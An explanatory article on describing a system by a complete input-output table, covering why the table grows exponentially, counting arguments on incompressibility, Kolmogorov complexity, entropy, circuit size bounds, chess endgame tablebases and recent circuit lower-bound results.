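# Describing a system by a complete table of inputs and outputs: why the table grows exponentially and what makes shorter descriptions possible

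## What a complete table of behaviour is and how many bits it takes

A complete table of behaviour describes a system by listing every input it could receive and the output it would give for each. The table leaves out the system's internal workings, so two devices with different wiring but identical responses have the same table, and anyone who has it can predict either device without error. Logicians define words such as "and" and "or" with small tables of this kind, engineers specify switching circuits with them, and chess programs use enormous ones in the endgame. The drawback is that each additional yes/no condition the system can respond to doubles the table's length, so three conditions take eight lines and thirty take more than a billion.

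Take a bathroom fan with three sensors, which register whether the light is on, whether the air is damp and whether the window is open. Each of these is an *input condition*, a feature of the situation that the system can respond to. The fan either runs (1) or stands still (0). Suppose the manufacturer has wired it like this:

| Light on | Air damp | Window open | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
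| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A *row* lists one value for every input condition, together with the output for that combination. The table is complete because its eight rows cover every possible combination. The *behaviour* is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of whether a relay, a chip, or an attendant with a switch produces it.

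A *bit* is a single 0 or 1, enough to distinguish two alternatives. The *output size*, b, is the number of bits needed to name one output. For this fan, b is 1; a fan with four speeds would need 2 bits, and one with 256 speeds would need 8. In general, m possible outputs need log₂ m bits, rounded up. Rounding up can waste a little space. With three possible outputs, each row takes two bits, so five rows take ten, but the five rows packed together would fit into eight bits because 3^5 is 243 and eight bits can distinguish 256 cases.

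The *description length* of a specification is the number of bits in it, provided that a reader can recover the behaviour from those bits in a language fixed beforehand. If the language could be chosen afterwards, one could declare that the single bit 1 means "the bathroom fan" and claim to have described the fan in one bit. The output column of the fan's table is eight bits long. An English rule can specify the same behaviour: "Run when at least two hold: light on, air damp, window shut." That is 60 characters, or 480 bits at eight bits a character, so for three conditions the table is much shorter. For thirty sensors, a similar rule would need a few hundred more characters to name them all, while the table would need over a billion bits.

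### From conditions to rows and bits

The number of rows follows from building the table one condition at a time. A single condition with v1 possible values gives v1 rows. When a condition with v2 values joins it, the whole earlier list has to appear once for each of the new values, which makes v1 × v2 rows, and every later condition multiplies the list again in the same way. For n conditions:

rows = v1 × v2 × … × vn

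bits = rows × b

The fan's table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. Replacing the damp sensor with one that distinguishes five levels of humidity would increase this to 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. When all n conditions are yes or no, the table has 2^n rows and takes b·2^n bits, where b is the number of bits stored in each row.

These formulas count only the output bits. The string 00101011 is the fan's entire table, because the inputs need not be written down once writer and reader have agreed on the order of the rows. In the table above, the three input columns, read as a binary number, run from 0 to 7. To find out what the fan does when the air is damp, the light off and the window shut, the reader converts 010 to 2, counts along the string from zero and finds a 1. If conditions can take more than two values, the reader calculates the row number by starting from zero and, for each condition in turn, multiplying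 the running total by the number of values that condition can take, then adding its present value. The output begins at the position in the string given by the row number times b.

Ludwig Wittgenstein made the same point about notation in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). He observed that once a rule fixes the order of the rows, the last column is enough to express the whole table. He therefore wrote "if p then q" as (TTFT)(p, q), with T for true and F for false.

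If the rows are in no particular order, each row must include its input. With n yes/no conditions and b-bit outputs, this adds n bits to every row, for a total of (n + b)·2^n bits. The fan's description grows from 8 bits to 32. With thirty conditions and 8-bit outputs, the unordered list is 4.75 times as long as the ordered one. The extra length adds no information about the fan's behaviour, which is the same for all 40,320 possible orders of its eight rows.

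### Rows, bits and possible behaviours

People new to this subject often confuse the number of rows in a table, the number of bits the table takes, and the number of different behaviours that tables of that shape can describe. The first two are easy to confuse in the bathroom fan's table, which has 8 rows and takes 8 bits, but they are equal only because the output is one bit. A four-speed fan with the same sensors still has 8 rows, but its table takes 16 bits.

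The number of possible behaviours is much larger than the number of bits in a table. A table is a string of b·2^n bits. If each of the 2^b output codes stands for a different output, every such string describes a different behaviour, so there are 2^(b·2^n) possible behaviours. For the simple fan that is 2^8, or 256, and for the four-speed fan 2^16, or 65,536. Jukna's *Boolean Function Complexity* (2012) gives the one-bit case, 2^(2^n), and calls it doubly exponential in n. Adding a yes/no condition doubles the table's rows and bits and squares the number of possible behaviours.

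The last two quantities are nevertheless related, because the number of bits in a table is exactly the number needed to pick one behaviour out of all the possible ones. If we know only a device's sensors and outputs, we have to treat its behaviour as *unrestricted*, meaning that any row can hold any output. A counting argument shows that most unrestricted behaviours have no description much shorter than the table. Any shortening must come from *structure*, meaning any regularity that rules out some behaviours in advance.

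With 8-bit outputs, one byte per row, the numbers run as follows.

| Yes/no conditions | Rows | Size of one table | Digits in the number of possible behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 kibibyte | 2,467 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 mebibyte | about 2.5 million |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1 gibibyte | about 2.6 billion |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | about 2 × 10^90 bytes | about 5 × 10^90 |

A phone can hold the table for 30 conditions, but nothing could hold the table for 300. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain roughly 10^80 atoms, and each one would have to store about twenty billion rows. Even an ordinary input can have this many conditions. A black-and-white picture of 18 by 18 dots has 324, one for each dot.

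The table's size grows exponentially only with the number of conditions. It is proportional to the number of rows, one for each distinct situation, and to b, the number of bits in each output. Going from 8-bit to 16-bit outputs therefore doubles the table, as would adding one yes/no condition. Refining a single condition also increases the size fairly slowly, since a condition with 1,024 values enlarges the table only as much as ten yes/no conditions.

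Both counts are older than computers. A truth table is a complete table in this sense. Its input conditions are statements that may be true or false, and its one-bit output is the truth value of a compound statement built from them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic*, truth tables were at least implicit in the work of several nineteenth-century logicians, including Charles Sanders Peirce and William Stanley Jevons. They appeared explicitly in Eugen Müller's work by 1909 and became popular in the early 1920s, perhaps through Emil Post and Wittgenstein.

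Jevons encountered this growth when he solved logic problems by writing out every combination of the terms involved and striking out those that the premises excluded. He had the combinations engraved on a slate so that he didn't have to keep copying them. In 1869 he built a "logical piano", a keyboard machine that displayed the 16 combinations of four terms, according to the IEEE Computer Society. He thought the method was hardly usable beyond six terms, which have 64 combinations. He also counted the ways of keeping some combinations and striking out the others, which is the number of possible output columns: 16 for two terms, 256 for three, 65,536 for four, and 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 for six. He went through all 256 cases for three terms himself, but expected that sorting the cases for four terms into types would take years.

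Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* gives general formulas for the two counts. Proposition 4.27 counts the possibilities for n atomic facts, each of which may exist or not, with a sum of binomial coefficients, K_n = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,n). The terms count the cases in which no fact exists, exactly one exists, and so on up to all n. For three facts the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, and in general it equals 2^n, the number of rows. Proposition 4.42 applies the same sum to the rows and gives L_n = 2^(K_n), the number of ways a statement can agree or disagree with them. Proposition 5.101 lists all sixteen output columns for two statements, from the one that is true in every row to the one that is false in every row.

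### Inputs that stretch over time or vary continuously

The fan responds only to the present moment. A system that can respond to everything it has observed so far needs a row for each possible history. If it can receive any of k observations at each step, there are k histories after the first step, k^2 after the second, and k^T after step T. A system that has to give an output after every step therefore needs

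k + k^2 + … + k^T rows.

If S is the sum, subtracting S from kS cancels every term except the last term of kS and the first term of S. This leaves (k − 1)·S = k^(T+1) − k, so S = k(k^T − 1)/(k − 1) for any k above 1. With two possible observations, ten steps require 2,046 rows and thirty steps require 2,147,483,646. With ten possible observations, ten steps require 11,111,111,110. The final step alone accounts for about half of the rows when k is 2 and nine tenths when k is 10. The table needs no columns for the system's own past outputs, because in a deterministic system they follow from the table and the observations.

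*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay about when goal-directed behaviour implies a goal-directed inner organisation, uses such a table. Each row gives the next action for one sequence of past observations, and the number of rows grows exponentially with time. A system that keeps only a summary of its past, called its *state*, may need far less storage than the table.

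A fixed window of memory keeps the table finite however long the system runs. The standard small example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. A player always scores more in a round by defecting, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how strategies for this game can evolve under selection. One round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy based on the last three rounds needs a table of 4^3 = 64 rows. The rows cover every combination of six yes/no conditions, one for each player's move in each of the three rounds. Each row holds one bit, cooperate or defect, so the table takes 64 bits and there are 2^64 such strategies, the same twenty-digit number that Jevons reached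 for six terms.

Those 64 rows don't cover the first three moves, which come before there are three rounds to remember. Separate rows for histories of no rounds, one round and two rounds would add 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 bits, for a total of 85. Axelrod instead gave each strategy six extra bits that specify three imaginary rounds before the first. The ordinary 64 rows then determine the opening moves too, and the whole strategy takes 70 bits. However, the strategy can no longer treat the real opening differently from a later point in the game with the same three-round history.

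A measured quantity such as temperature can take any value within a range, but a table can list only finitely many, so whoever writes the table has to choose a resolution. If ε is the smallest difference that counts, as a fraction of the full range, then each quantity has about 1/ε distinguishable values and d quantities give about (1/ε)^d rows. Three gauges read to one per cent give a million rows, and ten gauges give 10^20. Halving ε multiplies the number of rows by 2^d, which is 1,024 for ten gauges. Such a table is complete only for the rounded readings. It has one entry for all the temperatures within a step, so if the system's response changes within that step, the table is wrong for some of those temperatures.

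The two extensions are equivalent. A single gauge read to one per cent at ten successive moments has as many possible ten-reading histories as ten such gauges have joint readings at one moment.

### Chess endgame tables

The largest complete tables in everyday use are chess endgame tablebases. A tablebase has an entry for every position with a given small number of pieces on the board, including the kings. Each entry records whether the side to move wins, draws or loses with perfect play, and usually some measure of how long the win takes. Programs compute the entries backwards. They first mark the checkmates, then the positions from which a player can force a marked position on the next move, and repeat this step until they find no new positions to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

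The input here is a position, which Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* defines by the placement of the pieces, the side to move, and the rights to castle and to capture en passant (a special pawn capture that is legal only on the very next move). Mirror images and colour-swapped copies count as the same position. The definition leaves out the earlier moves of the game, even though two drawing rules depend on them. A game can end in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, or when a position occurs three times. According to Kryukov, the omission does little harm because a side that plays a win perfectly never repeats a position, and a table that measures the distance to the next capture or pawn move can account for the fifty-move rule without storing a move counter. If the input had to include the game's history, the table would grow as described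 above for histories.

The next table sets Kryukov's counts beside the sizes in Syzygy, the most widely used format. The programmer Ronald de Man designed it.

| Pieces | Combinations of pieces | Distinct legal positions | Size in the Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 368,079 | 26 kilobytes |
| 4 | 30 | 125,246,598 | 4.3 megabytes |
| 5 | 110 | 25,912,594,054 | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | 365 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 160 gigabytes |
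| 7 | 1,001 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 2,520 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 | 1.5 to 2 petabytes (estimate) |

Going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by 90, about as much as adding six or seven yes/no conditions would. A factor of about 2.5 comes from the larger choice of pieces, and a factor of 36 from the squares on which the extra piece can stand. Even the finished tables have gaps, because their makers normally leave out positions in which a player may still castle. By Kryukov's count, these are about 0.16 per cent of the seven-piece positions.

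The seven-piece Syzygy set took five months to compute and was ready in August 2018. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess server Lichess, revoof gives its size as around 0.35 bits per position. The formula for an unrestricted table gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for win, draw or loss alone, without any information about distance, so chess outcomes are far from unrestricted. According to revoof, the tables with six pieces against a bare king make up only one per cent of the set, because trivial endgames compress so well. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, found that Syzygy was the most compact of the representations they compared but also the slowest to answer a query.

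Keeping the rows in a fixed order saves a lot of space, because the table doesn't have to store a position with each entry. Identifying one seven-piece position among all the others takes 49 bits, so labelling every entry would add about 2.6 petabytes, some 140 times the size of the present files.

Only part of the eight-piece table exists. Lichess published it in February 2026 and described it in *Op1*. It covers positions, except very one-sided ones, in which at least one white pawn faces a black pawn on the same file. It has about 5 × 10^14 entries and takes up 63 tebibytes. Here too the program turns the position into an index and reads the value stored there. The table contains 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach meet the opposing-pawn condition. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) points to one position in the table that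 takes 584 moves to win.

The estimate for the full eight-piece set comes from De Man himself, who posted it in May 2026 under the name syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. He first doubted that anyone would ever compute the set, but became more hopeful after generating two of its 2,520 tables. He thought one of the largest tables without pawns would take perhaps two weeks, and one with a single pawn perhaps a month. He now saw the main obstacle as finding someone to store and distribute two petabytes. That much space would also hold a complete table of one-byte outputs for any behaviour that depends on fifty yes/no conditions, but not fifty-one.

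A table for the whole game of chess, with all 32 pieces, would be far too large to store. Kryukov cites John Tromp's upper bound of 2^155 positions, or about 5 × 10^46. Even at a third of a bit per position, a table with that many positions would take around 2 × 10^45 bytes.

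## Why an unrestricted behaviour needs the whole table

The chess tables compress well because the results of chess endings follow patterns. Hardly any tables of unrestricted behaviour can be shortened like that, and we can prove it by counting the possible descriptions.

Write L for the table's b·2^n bits. As long as every output code names a different output, there are 2^L behaviours, and no two of them can share a description. The strings of 0s and 1s shorter than L bits are the empty string, two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on:

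1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−1) = 2^L − 1

That is one fewer than the number of behaviours, so at least one behaviour has no description shorter than its table.

The same sum shows that few behaviours can be shortened by much. A description that saves at least k bits has at most L − k bits, and only 2^(L−k+1) − 1 strings are that short. The fraction of the 2^L behaviours that can be shortened by k bits or more is therefore less than 2^(1−k).

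For the bathroom fan, L is 8 and there are 256 behaviours. A description that saves at least three bits can have at most five bits, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 such strings. So at most 63 of the 256 behaviours can have a description that short, and at least 193 need six bits or more.

| Bits saved | Longest description | Behaviours, at most | Share of all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 7 bits | 255 | 99.6% |
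| 2 or more | 6 bits | 127 | 49.6% |
| 3 or more | 5 bits | 63 | 24.6% |
| 4 or more | 4 bits | 31 | 12.1% |
| 5 or more | 3 bits | 15 | 5.9% |

The limit on the share of behaviours that have a shorter description depends only on the number of bits saved. With thirty conditions and 8-bit outputs, the table takes about 8.6 billion bits. Saving even 100 of them is possible for fewer than one behaviour in 6 × 10^29, and saving one per cent is possible for fewer than one in 2^85,000,000. Matthew Ginsberg, an AI researcher, used this kind of count in 1989 to argue against equipping agents with a stored action for every possible situation.

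### Why a cleverer language does not help

No language can get round this, because the count relies only on each string describing at most one behaviour. The choice of language only affects which behaviours get the short strings.

Suppose a manufacturer sells eight models of fan, each with its own behaviour, and designs a description language around them. Each description is either a 0 followed by a three-bit model number or a 1 followed by the full eight-bit table. The eight models now take 4 bits each instead of 8, but the other 248 behaviours take 9. The average length over all 256 behaviours rises from 8 bits to about 8.84.

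No language can bring that average below 8 bits if each description has to show where it ends, as it must when several follow one another in a file. If the reader learns in some other way where a description ends, its length also carries information, and the best possible average falls to 6.04 bits. This saving stays below two bits however large the table is.

The most flexible description language is a general-purpose programming language. A description is then a program that prints the table and stops, and the length of the shortest such program is the table's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed this idea in the 1960s. The measure reflects any regularity that a computer can exploit. For example, if a device has thirty conditions and outputs 1 when an odd number of them hold, its table takes over a billion bits, but a program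 of a line or two can print it.

A program can always contain the whole table and an instruction to print it, so no table's complexity is more than L plus a small constant. By the counting argument, most tables have a complexity very close to L.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. Anyone can turn a short Python description into a C description by putting a Python interpreter, written in C, in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever behaviour the program describes, so the complexities of a table in the two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other.

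A one-megabyte interpreter adds about a thousandth to a one-gibibyte table. The constant is far larger than the fan's eight-bit table, so Kolmogorov complexity is almost uninformative about a behaviour this small.

### When some behaviours are more likely than others

The manufacturer's language works poorly for an arbitrary fan but well for most fans that people buy. Suppose that nine in ten of the fans sold are one of the eight models, all equally common, and that the tenth is equally likely to have any of the other 248 behaviours. The average description is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5 bits long, a little over half the length of the table.

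Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1948 how far such an average can fall. If behaviour i has probability p_i, the *entropy* of the distribution is

H = Σ p_i · log₂(1/p_i)

If a language's descriptions mark their own ends, their average length cannot be below the entropy H, and some such language comes within one bit of it. In the example, each of the eight models has probability 0.1125, so its log₂(1/p) is about 3.15 bits. Each of the other 248 behaviours has probability of about 0.0004, which gives about 11.28 bits. The entropy is the average of these values weighted by probability, 0.9 × 3.15 + 0.1 × 11.28, or about 3.96 bits. If all 256 behaviours were equally likely, the entropy would be exactly 8 bits, the length of the table.

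This saving requires the writer and reader to know the distribution beforehand, and H doesn't include the bits needed to communicate it. If they have the wrong distribution, their descriptions will be longer than necessary on average. When the fans are in fact drawn equally from all 256 behaviours, the manufacturer's language uses an average of 8.84 bits, compared with 8 for the table. Entropy is also an average over many devices, so an unusual fan still takes 9 bits to describe in this language, one more than the table.

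The distribution also determines what we can learn from observing the device. If all behaviours are equally likely, then even after we have seen every row but one, the remaining row is as likely to hold a 0 as a 1.

### Counting circuits

A table lists outputs without computing them, so a device that computes them might be much smaller. The standard model of such a device is a *circuit*, a loop-free network of *gates*. Each gate takes two bits and produces one, which can feed any number of later gates. There are sixteen two-input gates, one for each output column that Wittgenstein listed for two statements.

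Four gates are enough for the bathroom fan:

1. light on OR air damp
2. light on AND air damp
3. gate 1 AND NOT window open
4. gate 2 OR gate 3

Gate 4 gives the output. We can write this circuit as a string of bits, using 4 bits to specify which of the sixteen operations each gate performs. Each of a gate's two inputs comes from one of seven places, the three sensors and the four gates, so specifying it takes 3 bits. Each gate therefore takes 10 bits and the whole circuit takes 40, five times the length of the table.

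To find out whether circuits do better when there are many conditions, we can count them, taking one-bit outputs for simplicity. In a circuit with n conditions and g gates, each input to a gate comes from one of n + g places. The lecture notes *Hard functions* describe a circuit gate by gate in much this way, with a number for each gate and for the places its inputs come from. With sixteen operations to choose from, there are at most

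16^g · (n + g)^(2g)

lists of g gates. This counts each circuit many times, because the numbering of the gates is arbitrary. In the smallest circuit for a behaviour, no two gates compute the same thing, so renumbering them produces g! different lists for one circuit. We can therefore divide by g!, which is at least (g/e)^g. When g is much larger than n, the logarithm of the result is about

g · (log₂ g + 5.44) bits.

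Specifying each gate in a circuit of g gates takes roughly log₂ g bits. Circuits of this size can cover more than a negligible share of the 2^(2^n) behaviours only if the total for all g gates reaches about 2^n bits. When g is 2^n/n, log₂ g is n − log₂ n, or about n, so the total is about 2^n bits.

Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all behaviours need about 2^n/n gates. Beame and Sabharwal (2004) state this more precisely in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*. For any ε > 0, at least a fraction 1 − ε of behaviours need 2^n/n gates, minus a term that becomes negligible relative to 2^n/n as n grows.

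For thirty conditions, 2^n/n is about 35.8 million. Suppose we allow slightly fewer gates, 35 million. Specifying a circuit of that size takes about 30.5 bits per gate, so such circuits can cover at most about 2^1,068,000,000 behaviours. There are 2^1,073,741,824 possible behaviours, so fewer than one in 2^5,000,000 can have a circuit that small.

The number of gates needed depends on what a single gate can do. The lecture notes *Boolean Circuits* allow AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and the same kind of count then shows only that some behaviours need more than 2^(n/2)/4 gates. Such a gate can take any subset of the earlier signals, so describing it takes a number of bits proportional to n + g instead of log g, and fewer gates may be enough.

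### Lupanov's construction

Shannon's result is a lower limit. The obvious way to build a circuit from a table gives each row with output 1 its own detector, which is on only for that combination of conditions, and joins the detectors with ORs. According to Beame and Sabharwal, this takes around n·2^n two-input gates, or about 32 billion for thirty conditions. Oleg Lupanov, a Soviet mathematician, found a construction that needs only about 2^n/n gates for every behaviour. It saves gates by handling similar parts of the table together.

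For thirty conditions, it can work like this:

1. Arrange the 2^30 output bits in a grid. The first seven conditions select one of 128 lines, and the other 23 select one of 8,388,608 columns.
2. Cut the lines into seven bands of 18 or 19 lines. Within a band, each column shows a pattern of 18 or 19 bits. There are only 262,144 or 524,288 possible patterns, so many columns must show the same one.
3. Build a detector for every column, which takes about 8.4 million gates. Within each band, join the detectors of all columns that show the same pattern. This takes slightly fewer than 8.4 million OR gates per band, and about 56 million for all seven.
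4. For each pattern in each band, build a signal from the first seven conditions that is on for the lines where the pattern has a 1. Combine it with the signal for the matching columns using an AND, and join all the results with ORs. This takes about 7 million gates.

The total is about 72 million gates, roughly twice Shannon's lower limit. The third step uses the most gates, but it needs only one per column and band, so each gate handles 18 or 19 bits of the table.

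In general, bands of s lines need about 2^n/s gates for this step. Lupanov's method uses about 3·log₂ n conditions for the lines and sets s to about n − 5·log₂ n. As n grows, the ratio s/n approaches 1, and the number of gates in the other steps becomes negligible compared with 2^n/n.

A typical behaviour needs a circuit of about 2^n/n gates. Each gate takes about n bits to describe, so describing the circuit takes about 2^n bits, as many as the table.

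### Why we cannot prove that a given table is incompressible

The counting argument shows that incompressible behaviours are extremely common, but it doesn't identify one. Tossing a coin for every row will almost certainly produce an incompressible table, but it is generally impossible to prove that a particular table is incompressible.

We can prove that a table is compressible by finding one short program that prints it, but to prove that it is incompressible we would have to rule out every program shorter than the table. Running them all would not settle the question, because some never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which.

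Chaitin showed that a more ingenious proof can't overcome this limit either. Given a system of axioms that proves only true statements, and a large number T, a program can go through all possible proofs in order. It stops when it finds a proof that some table has Kolmogorov complexity greater than T, and prints that table.

The program contains a proof checker, the axioms and the number T. The first two have a fixed length, and writing T takes only about log₂ T bits, so for a large enough T the program is shorter than T bits. If its search succeeded, it would print a table proved to have no program that short. The axioms prove only true statements, so the search never succeeds, and the axioms cannot prove that any table's complexity exceeds T.

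The limit is low enough to affect tables of ordinary size. A proof checker for standard set theory fits into a few kilobytes, while a table with twenty yes/no conditions and one-bit outputs takes 128 kibibytes. Nearly all tables of that size are incompressible, but nobody can prove this about any particular one from the usual axioms of mathematics.

Circuits don't have this problem, since every circuit produces its output after a fixed number of steps. In principle, we could compare a table with every smaller circuit to establish the minimum number of gates, but the number of circuits makes this difficult.

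### Behaviours defined by a rule

Mathematicians want to prove such a minimum for a behaviour defined by a simple rule for every n. They call such a behaviour *explicit*, usually meaning that it belongs to P or NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly.

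The requirement matters because hard behaviours are easy to define if we ignore how long their outputs take to compute. If we list behaviours by their tables in dictionary order, one example is the first that no circuit with fewer than 2^n/n gates computes. A short program can print its table by searching through all smaller circuits, so its Kolmogorov complexity is small even though it needs a huge circuit.

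Ravi Kannan used a milder definition of this kind. As Beame and Sabharwal explain, he proved that for every fixed k, some behaviour in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class just above NP, needs more than n^k gates. This class allows definitions of the form "there is an x such that for every y". In the exponential-time counterpart of this class, two opposed advisers each give a judge an exponentially long argument, and the adviser who is right has an argument that wins whatever the other submits. In *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*, Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2024) found a behaviour in the exponential-time class that needs about as many gates as a typical behaviour, provided the judge also gets one extra bit for each input length.

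Progress has been much slower for problems in P and NP. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), a computation of T steps on a Turing machine with several tapes, a standard theoretical computer, can be turned into a circuit of O(T log T) gates. If some problem in NP needed more gates than any fixed power of n, no such machine could solve it in polynomial time, which would settle the famous P versus NP question by showing that the two classes are different.

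A circuit for any behaviour that depends on all n of its conditions needs at least n − 1 gates, because each gate combines two signals into one. For half a century, the main method for improving this bound was *gate elimination*. Fixing an input at 0 or 1 makes some of the gates it feeds constant or redundant, so they can be removed. If each fixed input allows at least three gates to be removed and leaves a behaviour of the same kind, the original circuit had about 3n gates or more.

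This method advanced slowly. With all sixteen gates available, Larry Stockmeyer and Wolfgang Paul proved a lower bound of 2.5n gates in 1977, and Norbert Blum proved 3n in 1984. Find, Golovnev and colleagues raised the record to (3 + 1/86)n in 2016, in *A better-than-3n lower bound for the circuit complexity of an explicit function*. Li and Yang reached 3.1n in 2022, and Mishra and Santhanam reached 4n in November 2026, each apart from smaller terms. In April 2026, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* noted that nobody could name a behaviour in NP that needs 10n gates, and that one formal version of gate elimination can't prove a bound above 5n.

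For 3-SAT, the best-known problem in NP, the proven limit is lower still. The input is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The output is 1 if the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, raised the limit for one way of writing the formulas in bits from n − 1 to (17/7)n, or about 2.43n, ignoring smaller terms.

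The proof gives a weight of 7 to gates that compute XOR or its negation and 4 to gates of the AND and OR type, with small deductions for certain wiring patterns. It then shows that there is always an input that can be fixed to lower the total weight by at least 14. A separate algebraic argument shows that the circuit must contain at least about one gate of the AND and OR type per input. Raising the weight of these gates from 4 to 7 therefore adds about 3 per input, for a total of about 17. Since every gate now has weight 7, the circuit needs at least about 17/7 gates per input.

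The smallest formulas in this encoding take 558 bits. A typical behaviour with 558 conditions needs about 10^165 gates, while the easy argument gives a lower bound of only 557 gates for 3-SAT at this length. Most researchers expect the number of gates 3-SAT needs to grow faster than any fixed power of n.

### The first explicit bounds above a multiple of n

All these records are fixed multiples of n. In November 2026, OpenAI proved the first limit that eventually exceeds every such multiple for an explicit behaviour. The behaviour is *element distinctness*, which takes a list of words and outputs 1 if no word occurs twice. Jukna credits it to Paul Beame and Stephen Cook and shows one way in which it is complicated. If we fix all the words except one, the output depends only on the remaining word. Different ways of fixing the others produce at least 2^(N/2)/N different behaviours, where N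 is the length of the list in bits.

OpenAI's proof concerns tensor networks, which are small, connected arrays of numbers that one multiplies and sums along their connections. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a machine-checked translation to ordinary circuits. A circuit with N inputs and s gates becomes a network with at most N + 3s + 2 nodes, so a circuit can't be much smaller than the smallest network. For a list of 2^w words of 2w bits each, the number of gates must therefore grow at least as fast as N·(log N)^η, for some η above zero that the proof doesn't specify.

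An earlier result has a definite exponent but a much less explicit behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm can also count a formula's solutions. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes how a faster algorithm leads to a lower bound on circuits.

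The behaviour gives the individual bits of the first solution to an exponentially long formula. If small circuits could compute it, a machine that is allowed to guess could guess such a circuit and use the fast counting algorithm to check that the solution violates no clause. The machine would then solve certain problems faster than is possible under a known theorem. The behaviour therefore needs at least a constant times m·√(log m) gates for infinitely many input lengths m. It belongs to E^NP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time if it can also get instant answers to questions in NP.

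Much stronger limits are known for restricted kinds of circuit. Rao (2026), in *Monotone circuit lower bounds from spread matchings*, studied circuits without NOT gates that decide whether all n points in a network, split into two groups, can be paired so that each point is connected to its partner in the other group. These circuits need at least exp(c·√n) gates for some constant c above zero. If NOT gates are allowed, the number of gates needed is no longer exponential but bounded by a fixed power of n, because fast algorithms for the problem exist.

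Restricting the operations to addition and multiplication also makes strong proofs possible. The *permanent* of an n-by-n matrix is a sum of products of its entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved in November 2026 that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more operations to compute the permanent than any fixed power of n. The result doesn't carry over to circuits that work on bits, which may be much more powerful. OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, but Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that there is no corresponding proof for circuits that work on bits.

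Element distinctness can't give a much higher lower bound for circuits with all sixteen gates, because relatively small circuits can compute it. Comparing every pair of words takes at most 4N² gates for N input bits, and sorting the list first so that equal words become neighbours reduces this to about N log N. A list of 1,024 words of 20 bits has 20,480 input bits, so comparing every pair takes at most 1.7 billion gates. A typical behaviour with 20,480 conditions needs so many gates that the number has more than 6,000 digits.

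## Which rows can be left out, and how much each omission saves

Most behaviours need the whole table, but the ones people build or study usually satisfy a restriction known in advance. We can work out how much a restriction saves by counting the behaviours that satisfy it. If there are M, the writer and reader can number them and identify any one with log₂ M bits, rounded up. By the earlier counting argument, most of the M behaviours need nearly that many bits in any language.

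For a device with twenty yes/no conditions and a one-bit output, the table below shows how many rows are needed under each of six restrictions. The last column shows the effect of adding a twenty-first condition.

| What we know in advance | Number of possible behaviours | Bits, 20 conditions | Bits, 21 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |
| Turning a condition on never turns the output off | at least 2^184,756 | at least 184,756 | at least 352,716 |
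| The output is a weighted vote against a threshold | at most 2^340 | at most 340 | at most 377 |
| The output is 0 except in ten rows | C(2^20, 10) | 179 | 189 |
| The conditions settle the output in order of priority | at most 20! × 2^40 | at most 102 | at most 108 |
| Only the number of "yes" conditions matters | 2^21 | 21 | 22 |
| Only three conditions matter | at most C(20,3) × 2^8 | 19 | 19 |

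If only three of 20 conditions matter, there are 1,140 ways to choose them and 256 possible tables for each choice. Specifying one of these 291,840 combinations takes 19 bits. In general, a description with k relevant conditions out of n needs about log₂ C(n,k) + 2^k bits, so its length grows exponentially with k, not n. Three relevant conditions out of a thousand take only 36 bits. Many software faults depend on only a few conditions.

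When the output depends only on how many of the 20 conditions hold, one output bit for each count from 0 to 20 is enough. Jukna calls such behaviours symmetric. The bit for a count of ten replaces 184,756 rows of the complete table.

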